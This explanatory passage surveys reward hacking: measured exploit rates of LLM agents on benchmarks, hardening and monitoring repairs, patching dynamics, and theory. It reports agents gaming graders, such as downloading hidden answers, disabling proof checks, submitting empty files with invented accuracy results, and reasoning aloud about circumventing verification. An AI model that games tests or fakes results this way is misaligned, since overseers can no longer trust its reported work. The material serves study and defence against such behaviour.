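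The breakdown by task is less convincing. Thaman describes a design with 240 separately graded steps and 35 longer chains of steps for each model. At that size, V3's rate of 0.6% amounts to about two exploits, yet the paper reports exploits by V3 in all four families of tasks, which would require at least four. The difference between about two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero is still far too large to be due to chance.

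*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined records of existing runs and found reward hacking in 314 of 456, or 69%. The paper says this confirms the scale of the problem, but its sample does not support a general rate. The records were a small selection with complete files, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs, and included exploits that somebody had deliberately elicited. The benchmarks SkillsBench and ClawsBench supplied over 31,000 of the runs but only 73 of the selected records. The other 383 came from checks by the maintainers of a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.

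The records are more useful for understanding how exploits happen. Agents typically worked on the task first. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success at 76%. One agent, which had to group records from a telecommunications company, downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and earned full marks by submitting groups based on them. Another had to prove a theorem using software that checks each step. It changed a setting in the submitted file that switched off part of the check, which let an invalid proof pass.

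### Why the rates can't be compared

The three percentages measure different things, as the table shows.

| Percentage | What it counts | Instructions to the agents | How the sample was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Tasks with a confirmed exploit | Look for exploits | Tasks from five public benchmarks |
| 0–13.9% | Graded steps and chains with an exploit | Complete the task | New tasks with shortcuts available |
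| 69% | Selected runs with an exploit or an attempt at one | Varied | Complete records, some with elicited exploits |

Correct measures of how common exploits are can differ widely for the same agent and benchmark, depending on what they count. Suppose 18 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have a faulty grader, and an agent exploits the fault in one of every 20 attempts at those tasks. Then 18% of tasks are exploitable, but only 0.9% of all attempts are exploits. If a researcher collects the 90 exploits from 10,000 attempts and adds 40 runs without exploits for comparison, 69% of the resulting records contain an exploit.

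*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoids comparing numbers across papers when the methods differ so much that the papers estimate different quantities. The percentages here also estimate different quantities, so they aren't comparable. None of them gives the rate of exploits during training, which would depend on the tasks, the grader and the stage of training.

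### When exploits are slow to appear

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of faulty grader. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the fault. The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. The researchers had expected exploits to appear easily in training.

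EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the rewards from the faulty grader and a secure one. In the training run EleutherAI presents, this gap grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests had missed.

The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another.

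By contrast, the Qwen Team's models did learn to retrieve fixes during training. The type of exploit may explain part of the difference. Retrieving the fix can work on almost any bug from a public project, so every success reinforces a method the model can use again on the next task. EleutherAI used 26 types of exploit, with an average of about 29 problems per type, and success with one type did not necessarily help with another.

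Rare exploits get little reinforcement. If a model tries an exploit in one attempt out of 1,000 and makes eight attempts per task, the exploit appears in fewer than 1% of tasks. Even then, it has no advantage over the other seven attempts if they pass honestly. Its advantage is largest when the other seven fail, so training reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve.

### Repairs and their measured effect

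The most direct fix is to keep the tests and solutions away from the agent. *One to More, More to One* transfers only the submitted code changes to a separate copy of the project and grades them there, using tests the agent has never controlled. It also removes later version history but keeps the labels that mark earlier versions, because some projects use them to work out their version number and won't build without them. *Maco-RL* removes leftover copies of the code and restores protected test files before grading. Neither paper measures how much these changes reduced exploits.

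Thaman did measure the effect of a hardened environment, using four changes separately and together. Without them, the exploit rate was 6.5%.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Grader outside the agent's reach, with strict checks on the format of its output | 3.8% |
| Fewer files the agent can read | 4.1% |
| Extra checks that each step was carried out | 4.4% |
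| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. If the four changes had worked independently, they would have left a rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate was slightly lower, which suggests that the changes closed different loopholes.

The baseline exploit rate of 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' average elsewhere in the paper, which is 4.6%, although their average success rate of 83.1% fits the baseline. The hardening test may have used a different mix of runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that hardening removed most of the exploits than to rely on the exact reduction of 5.7 percentage points.

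Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of isolation without rerunning the agents, by checking which of the recorded exploits each of six security measures would have made impossible. The most effective measure was running the grader in a separate environment. This would have closed the routes in 82 to 95% of the affected tasks for each of four types of exploit: reading protected information, changing trusted files, passing unauthorised content to the grader and interfering with the source of the reward. Blocking network access would have prevented only about 2% of the exploits of the types it affected, because most agents in the sample used files already on the machine.

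These figures assume that an agent would not have found another route if the first had been closed. None of the six measures helps if the grader counts a crash as a pass, or if its tests don't describe the task properly. For example, the lookup table for medians would pass the three tests even if the grader ran on a separate computer.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tried penalising the behaviour directly. A monitor checks each attempt during training for known shortcuts, such as opening the original fix, and reduces the reward if it finds one. The team updates the list of shortcuts as training goes on. The table shows the average results on three sets of bug-fixing tasks after training.

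| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost 8 percentage points, while the number of apparently honest solutions rose by half. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. During that model's training, the pass rate could stay high even as honest performance dropped sharply towards the end.

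The monitor that penalised the shortcuts also counted them for these results. It classified an attempt as honest if the shortcut was not on its list. The results therefore show that known shortcuts became rare, but finding out how many unknown ones remained would require a separate review.

Asking the model to behave is much easier, but doesn't seem to work well. Rogero reproduces a 2025 table from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the original instructions, the rate of reward hacking on one task was 80%. The rate was 70% when "Please do not reward hack" was added, and 95% when the model was instead asked to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

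### Models that can read the task

The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners was given no description of the race, so it had no way to infer that the designers wanted it to finish. A language model usually has the task in writing, and its training on human text helps it work out what the designer wants. A model that special-cases the tests may therefore be able to explain why its program doesn't solve the task.

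A language model can also find exploits by reading the grader's code to see what it doesn't check. Older agents had to come across them by trial and error, as the evolutionary search did when one of its programs happened to delete the target files. In one of Thaman's tasks, R1-Zero had to train a small machine learning model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

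R1-Zero described this in its written reasoning as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits this way, though written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Models sometimes refer to the grader openly. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that wrote during training, "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

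The training calculation is the same whether the model reasoned about the grader or found the exploit by chance. As with older agents, it depends on how often the exploit passes compared with an honest attempt. Thaman tested this by making the tasks harder while leaving the same exploits available. The median honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, although the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself.

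Greater skill can therefore make an agent less likely to use an exploit. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the grader rewards a model for claiming that a program is correct, whether or not it is. Models that were better at producing evidence the grader could check made fewer unsupported claims. The same effect may explain why the more skilled Minecraft agent did not learn to fake a crafting table.

But skill also helps a model find exploits, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero also cites a benchmark, SpecBench, in which more capable models hacked less. The same training method could produce both results if the more capable models had improved more at solving tasks than at finding loopholes in one benchmark, and the reverse in the other.

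## Why closing one loophole tends to expose another

The robot arm's reward function has several loopholes, so fixing one may still not get the block onto the shelf. The table shows what five policies earn under the original reward and after the designer adds each of three patches in turn. As before, γ is 0.99, episodes have no time limit, and the figures leave out the energy penalty. The true value is the designer's judgement of the outcome, on an invented scale. In the one new policy, the arm grasps the block at step 20 and throws it straight up, so the block passes shelf height at step 25.

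| Policy | True value | Original reward | Grasp bonus only once | Block must also be still for ten steps | Block must also be over the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp and release forever | 0 | 6.86 | −9.17 | −9.17 | −9.17 |
| Throw the block up on the spot | −5 | 6.46 | 6.46 | −9.17 | −9.17 |
| Lift the block on the spot | 0 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 4.27 | −9.17 |
| Carry the block to the shelf | 10 | 4.04 | 4.04 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
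| Leave the block alone | 0 | −10.00 | −10.00 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Under the original reward, repeated grasping, throwing, and lifting all earn more than carrying. Limiting the grasp bonus makes repeated grasping worthless, so throwing then earns the most. Requiring the block to be still rules out throwing, because a thrown block keeps moving in the air, but lifting then earns the most. Carrying earns the most only when the reward also depends on the block's position.

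Throwing and lifting had both earned more reward than carrying from the start, but repeated grasping had earned more still. Each patch therefore exposed an exploit that already existed, though it would look new to a designer watching the arm. The next exploit can also be worse than the last, because training depends only on the reward and not on the true value. Limiting the grasp bonus, for example, turns a harmless arm into one that throws blocks.

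The designer can stop patching when no unwanted policy has a higher return than the intended one. Removing an exploit doesn't always bring the designer closer to that point, because patches often affect the intended policy too. Waiting ten steps for the block to be still delays the success bonus, so the return for carrying drops from 4.04 to 3.45. An unwanted policy with a return of 3.80 that the stillness condition didn't affect would have been harmless before this patch and would be an exploit after it.

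A penalty can also create an exploit. Suppose the designer had dealt with the repeated grasping by subtracting 1 whenever the arm let go of the block. Repeated grasping would no longer increase the return, but an arm that leaves the block on the shelf has to let go of it, which lowers the return by 0.61 at step 50. An arm that holds the block still just above the shelf passes the final version of the check without letting go, so hovering would earn 0.61 more than finishing the job.

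### The nearest unblocked strategy

A patch that defines an exploit too narrowly leaves similar exploits in place. Suppose the designer withholds the bonus for any grasp within five steps of the previous one. A six-step loop still collects the bonus and earns 4.12 in total, slightly more than carrying earns under the original check, while a seven-step loop would earn only 2.16. Throwing earns more than carrying or looping, but an agent that learns by small adjustments may well lengthen its loop by a step before it ever throws a block.

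If a penalty rules out the best-scoring behaviour, the next-best may be a very similar behaviour that just avoids the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". It is described in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an undated article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The idea is also in the reading list in MIRI's *The AI Alignment Problem*. The list accompanies a talk given on 5 May 2016 (Yudkowsky, 2016, *AI Alignment*), so the idea is probably at least that old.

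The article's main example is a thought experiment about a powerful AI system whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers giving them cocaine or a new drug that is not on any list, or paying humans to administer heroin. Each penalty works until the system becomes capable enough to find an option that the penalty does not cover.

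Arbital lists three preconditions for one loophole to replace another. The system must be searching for any behaviour that meets its goal, so that it can replace a blocked behaviour with a similar one. There must be too many possible behaviours for the designer to describe every close variant of the blocked one. And the designer must be unable to specify exactly what counts as success. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions for that, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so a programmer who rewards winning doesn't need to keep adding patches.

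In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers do write rewards as one quantity minus a list of penalties, and they sometimes succeed. A commenter on the article objected that sensible people would not build a system to maximise such a reward, because the design is obviously hopeless. This may be right for a goal such as human happiness, but it is less convincing for a task such as putting a block on a shelf. A designer can describe that result fairly exactly, as with checkmate.

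### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They compared a written reward with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_written(π) > J_written(π′)

Here J is the expected return. Switching from π′ to π then raises the written return and lowers the true one. Under the arm's original reward, lifting the block on the spot (π) and carrying it to the shelf (π′) are such a pair.

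A reward can fail to meet this strict definition even if it ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose the arm makes a single choice that leads to one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | True reward | Written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Block in the middle of the shelf | 10 | 10 |
| Block at the edge of the shelf | 6 | 8 |
| Block on the floor | 0 | 0 |

An arm that always puts the block at the edge has a true return of 6 and a written return of 8. An arm that reaches the middle 70% of the time and otherwise drops the block has a return of 7 under both rewards. The designer should choose the second arm, but the first has the higher written return. Any written reward for the edge other than 6 would also rank the two arms wrongly at some success rate for the second arm.

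Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random. A written reward and a true reward are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.)

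The proof relies on a simple property of the return. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy takes action a in state s, on average, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

J = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The return is therefore linear in these visit counts: each extra visit adds the same amount, however many there already are. If two rewards do not rank policies identically, and neither is constant, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make small changes in every direction the environment allows, so some pair of policies differs in exactly this way.

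A patched reward is still a written reward, so the theorem applies after any number of patches. Unless the patched reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, it puts at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. That pair may not matter, though, because the designer mainly needs the intended policy to rank first. In the example with three outcomes, always putting the block in the middle is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that learns perfectly will do what the designer wants.

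Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are close to the best under the written reward does not remove its disagreements with the true reward, although it can make them small. An arm that uses the middle 90% of the time and the edge otherwise has a true return of 9.6 and a written return of 9.8. An arm that uses the middle 97% of the time and otherwise drops the block gets 9.7 under both. The written reward ranks these two arms in the wrong order, but choosing the worse one lowers the true return by only 0.1. The loss is much larger if the best policy under the written reward is itself an exploit, as with the arm's original reward.

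The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward, some written reward is then unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. Its ranking differs only in treating some policies as equal that the true reward ranks differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear return can only rise, fall or stay constant throughout, so it can't give two policies the same value and still separate the others.

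The paper's example of a cleaning robot shows that whether a reward is hackable can depend on which policies the robot can follow. The robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the designer values each clean room at 1. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the designer would rather have two clean rooms. Adding the bedroom to the reward makes it unhackable, because the robot may ignore the kitchen but never earns more for cleaning fewer rooms. If the robot can also act at random, however, the reward is hackable again. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0, even though the designer prefers it.

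The guarantee for finite lists is only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer still has to find it. The lists can also be enormous. An agent with 20 states and four actions in each has about a trillion policies that never act at random.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains a guarantee for a repaired reward by comparing only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. Moving from the reference to that policy can't raise the return under the written reward while lowering the true return. The guarantee is useful if the reference policy is already good, but it doesn't rule out exploits among other policies.

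Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts disagreements between the written and true rewards in both directions, including cases where the written reward undervalues behaviour with a high true return. It also doesn't account for how likely an agent is to find a policy. The theorem explains why patches rarely produce a perfect reward, but it can't predict whether another exploit will appear.

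### What happens to things the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models rewards that omit something the designer cares about. The modeled world has L attributes, and the designer always wants more of each, but the written reward covers only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so an agent that keeps increasing some attributes eventually has to reduce others.

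The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward function ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and earn more reward, so the state would not be final.

For example, a hypothetical delivery robot divides 100 units of effort between speed, careful handling, quietness and battery life, and none of the four amounts can fall below zero. The true value is the sum of their square roots, so each extra unit of effort on an attribute adds less value than the last. The written reward is the same sum, but only over the attributes it includes.

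| Attributes in the reward | Effort on each | Effort on each omitted attribute | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 25 | None omitted | 20.0 |

If the robot started with 25 units on each attribute, training on any incomplete reward would make it worse. Adding an attribute to the reward improves the result, but the omitted attributes still get no effort. In this model, the patch doesn't lower them further, because they were already at their minimum. A designer who had noticed only the careless handling might still mistake the noise for a new problem.

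How much the designer can lose depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. For the delivery robot, the true value can't drop below 10 because no attribute goes below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either physically impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to the total value and cost, each attribute's benefit shrinks towards zero relative to its cost in resources, and the costs don't shrink to zero. These results hold for every incomplete reward, so adding one missing attribute doesn't solve the problem while another is still missing.

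The model describes the neglect of attributes left out of the reward better than it describes glitches. It assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. If the fastest motor were also the quietest, rewarding speed would make the robot quieter, and the designer could safely leave noise out of the reward. The model also doesn't cover a success check that passes by mistake, because its agent really does increase the attributes in the reward.

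The same paper describes conditions under which repeated changes to the reward do work. At regular intervals, the designer rewards the attributes that matter most in the current state, which for the delivery robot are the ones getting the least effort. If the agent changes the world slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources, each round improves the true value until the rewarded attributes all matter equally and at least one omitted attribute matters just as much. If the agent could waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch the agent off immediately.

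The designer in this model knows the value of every attribute at each update, but real designers usually discover a neglected attribute only after something goes wrong. The robot must also let the designer change its reward. The paper's alternative is to keep the omitted attributes fixed while the robot improves the others. This avoids the loss altogether, but a designer will have difficulty protecting an attribute they have forgotten.

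### The same reward with a stronger agent

An exploit can also appear when nobody changes the reward, because the agent has become capable enough to use it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments: traffic control, government policy during a pandemic, blood-glucose control for people with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these environments, trained agents on them, and measured the agents' behaviour with the true reward.

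Some of the rewards included the right quantities but weighted them wrongly, for example by giving too small a penalty for the acceleration that raises cars' emissions. Others used a different measure of the same goal, or measured the goal in only part of the environment. The researchers made the agents more capable by using larger neural networks, training for longer, allowing finer control over actions or making observations less noisy.

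In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car merging onto a busy highway. The written reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true reward depended on their average travel time. Agents with small networks let the car merge, but those with larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp, because merging would slow the more numerous cars on the highway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never arrived, so the average travel time got worse.

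The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents improved. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once capability passed some threshold, so a designer who tested only agents just below that threshold would have had little warning. In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall, at least over the range tested, so a flawed reward function did not always matter.

These agents were small by current standards, but the same thing can happen in environments that researchers have used for years. Skalse and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a better-optimised agent in Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, learned to cartwheel and exceeded all earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Pan and colleagues could vary one aspect of capability and keep the reward fixed, whereas the language model comparisons that disagree about the effect of capability changed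 several things at once.

It is hard to tell whether a patch caused the next exploit, because the agent may also have become more capable. Agents usually continue training after a patch, or start again with more computing power, so they might have found the second exploit anyway. To find out, researchers would need to train another agent for just as long without the patch. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers began to surf on boxes hundreds of millions of episodes after the researchers had walled in the playing area, so the timing is weak evidence that the walls caused it.

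### Attacking a reward again after a patch

Recent studies have tested patches more directly by searching for a new exploit once the old one stops working. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten benchmarks that grade AI agents on programming, web browsing and similar tasks. The researchers told a coding agent to find ways to score highly without doing the tasks. A second agent then patched the benchmark, and the first one tried again.

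Almost every patch stopped the original exploit, but when the attacker searched again, only four had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Those four were for benchmarks that already separated the agent from the grader and used fixed scoring rules. In several other benchmarks, the agent and grader shared an environment, and no small code change could make the grader's results trustworthy.

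The researchers then continued patching four of the better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks remained exploitable, and the attacker found nothing more on two of the benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld. Those two may still have exploits that this attacker missed. However, the attacker was told to look for exploits, which makes the test harder to pass than ordinary training would be.

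*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) measured how much exploits gained as well as whether they existed. Its rewards were lists of written criteria for judging a language model's answers. After the system added criteria to block a first exploit, an attacker found another in 247 of 293 cases. But as the system kept rewriting the criteria, the exploits' average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. In the robot arm's table, this would be like lowering the unwanted policies' rewards until they were about the same as the intended policy's.

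Patching was less successful in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), where the reward came from a neural network trained on preferences. The researchers added about 15,000 examples based on known exploits to the original 30,000 and retrained the network. A model trained on the new reward still exploited it, mostly in different ways. Hand-coded rewards have the advantage that a designer who adds a condition knows exactly which states it excludes, which isn't true of retraining a neural network.

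In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) followed patches for much longer. They wrote 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A language model proposed strategies, and another model simulated the results. After each round, the software turned every successful exploit into a new written rule. A strategy that broke one of these rules earned nothing.

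With this training, a model with 30 billion parameters found exploits that matched 61% of the historical amendments. Repeatedly prompting the same model with the growing list of rules, without training it, matched only 43%. Four other models trained this way matched between 46% and 52%. Two of them, from the same family with 4 and 9 billion parameters, performed almost identically, so a larger model wasn't always better at finding loopholes.

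In a longer experiment with five of the rule systems, the model was still finding new loopholes after 100 rounds. Some later strategies obeyed the wording of every new rule but used the same trick. A larger penalty has no effect on an exploit that doesn't trigger it, and making the scoring penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the total found.

The growing number of loopholes does not by itself mean that patching failed. Most of the long runs reached their highest scores early, and some of the later loopholes scored poorly. The training also rewarded strategies partly by their rank within a group, so the best of several bad strategies still earned a good reward. This encouraged the model to try new strategies even when no exploit scored particularly well. Liu and colleagues describe the simulation as evidence for a mechanism, not a measure of real-world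 damage.

### Patches that held

In some published cases, nobody reported a further exploit after the repair. When Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, his Pokémon agent stopped watching the animations and explored the map. Sims corrected two faults in his simulator, and his creatures then evolved movements that obeyed its physics. The Qwen Team blocked its agents' access to online copies of the code and judged that this had effectively stopped them from copying fixes.

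These reports are weaker evidence than the repeated attacks, because the researchers had reached their goal and had little reason to keep looking for loopholes. Whidden needed an agent that explored, and didn't have to prove that no animation in the game could distract it. But reaching the goal is enough for many projects, because a designer who trains one agent in one environment doesn't need a reward that no agent could exploit.

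Sometimes an exploit disappears without a patch. The Minecraft agent that started with better crafting skills did not learn to fake a crafting table, probably because real tools earned it more reward. Raising the reward an agent can get from the intended behavior affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the reward from the exploit. In the robot arm's original table, though, more skill alone would not be enough. Even if the arm carried the block to the shelf by step 30, as quickly as it can lift the block on the spot, it would avoid only part of the distance penalty. Carrying would then earn more than lifting, but still less than repeated grasping.

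### When a patch should work

A patch is likely to be the last one needed if it leaves the intended policy earning more reward than every unwanted policy the agent can realistically find, preferably by a clear margin. If only one exploit earns more than the intended policy, removing that exploit is enough. The designer can make this more likely by raising the reward for the intended result, but only if the exploits don't also earn the increased reward.

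The patch must also leave the intended policy intact. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) requires that the known correct solution to a programming task pass each new test and that the known exploit fail it. In one dataset, 290 of 324 confirmed wrong fixes now have a test that meets this standard. The rule catches a patch that would penalize the reference solution, but a different correct solution might still fail, and the next exploit might still pass.

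A patch can also succeed because the agent's search is limited. Suppose an exploit turns up by chance in one episode out of a million. An agent that trains for 100,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of encountering it, while one that trains for 10 million is almost certain to. This protection disappears if someone reuses the reward with more training or a better algorithm. Limiting what the agent can do, such as by keeping a robot from reaching the table it might otherwise push, is more dependable.

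A flaw matters in training only if the model produces answers that trigger it often enough to earn rewards for them, so counting known flaws does not reliably predict which ones a search will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues that used language models as graders. One grader often accepted bad answers in direct tests, but models trained on its judgements did not exploit it. Models did exploit a more accurate grader developed from it.

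Patches last longest when they fix the cause of an exploit instead of forbidding the behaviour that revealed it. Throwing the block up and lifting it on the spot both work because the success check ignores the block's position. Adding the position condition straight after limiting the grasp bonus would have removed both exploits and kept the return for carrying at 4.04. An arm could still have thrown the block through the space above the shelf, but requiring the block to rest on the shelf and touch nothing else would exclude both that and hovering.

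Potential-based shaping also removes the gain from every loop, whereas a ban on grasping again within five steps still leaves a gain from the six-step loop. For more advanced systems, Arbital similarly recommends specifying which strategies are allowed instead of listing forbidden ones. For the robot arm, a list of allowed strategies could rule out good solutions, just as a required sequence of events can, so it is better to specify the result exactly and leave the movement open, unless some movements are dangerous in themselves.

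## Testing a reward function and recognising its failures

Most designers look for faults in a reward function by training an agent on it, watching the result and changing the code. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, write a reward function for a small task.

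In this task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It counts as fed only if it ate in the last step, and it can eat only while it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added shaping.

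Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked how long it kept the agent fed. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible.

The main cause was that participants judged one state at a time. Most (83%) ranked the states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over an episode. One participant gave 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible.

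A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent leaving the water has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without getting thirsty. If it turns back as soon as it is thirsty, an average trip has about 5.5 steps hungry but not thirsty, 3.5 steps fed, and 6.1 steps hungry and thirsty on the way back. The average total reward is 5.5 × 0.3 + 3.5 × 1 − 6.1 × 1, or about −1. An agent that drinks for 15 steps instead earns up to 4.5.

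### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

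| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

How well a reward did in one setting therefore gave almost no indication of how well it would do in another. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each ranking rests on only ten training runs per reward. The most extreme case with different algorithms shows how much results varied between sets of runs. In the first ten runs, agents trained with one algorithm were fed for about 232,000 steps in total, and those trained with another for 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a difference that was still large but little more than half the earlier one.

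In the study with 30 participants, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. An earlier reward could easily count as clearly better, because it needed an average of only four more fed steps per episode, and the algorithm didn't have to be the one the participant had used. But some participants made their rewards much worse by continuing to edit. One tried a reward under which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, then submitted one under which it kept the agent fed for only 0.2.

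Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then change the training reward freely and still judge every version by the task reward.

### Scoring policies before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function without training an agent, by calculating the return of a few simple policies. These should include the intended policy, one that does nothing, one that repeats a rewarded event, and one that fails as early as possible. The intended policy should earn the most by a clear margin, and doing nothing should normally earn more than failing. Knox and colleagues did this kind of check for self-driving cars by comparing trips.

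Suppose a simulated robot vacuum cleaner has to clean a room and return to its charger. It earns 1 for each of 30 patches of dirt it collects and 20 for returning with the room clean. It loses 0.1 per step and 10 for falling down the stairs. The episode ends when it returns or falls, or after 400 steps, and there is no discounting. The robot can also empty its bin onto the floor. The table shows the returns under this reward and after two changes, which subtract 1 for every patch of dirt the robot dumps and raise the penalty for falling to 50.

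| Policy | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room and return at step 160 | 34 | 34 |
| Collect one patch, then dump and recollect it every four steps | 59 | −39 |
| Stand still | −40 | −40 |
| Fall down the stairs at step 5 | −10.5 | −50.5 |
| Collect ten patches in 400 steps without finishing | −30 | −30 |

Under the original reward, dumping and recollecting dirt earns more than cleaning the room, and falling earns more than standing still. The changes correct both faults.

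The table includes a beginner as its last policy because an agent has to go through clumsy behaviour before it can do the task. Under the changed reward, the beginner earns more than a robot that stands still. But if it falls halfway through, after 200 steps and five patches, its return is −65. If it falls like this in more than about 29% of episodes, standing still earns more on average, so the higher penalty has the same drawback as a large crash penalty.

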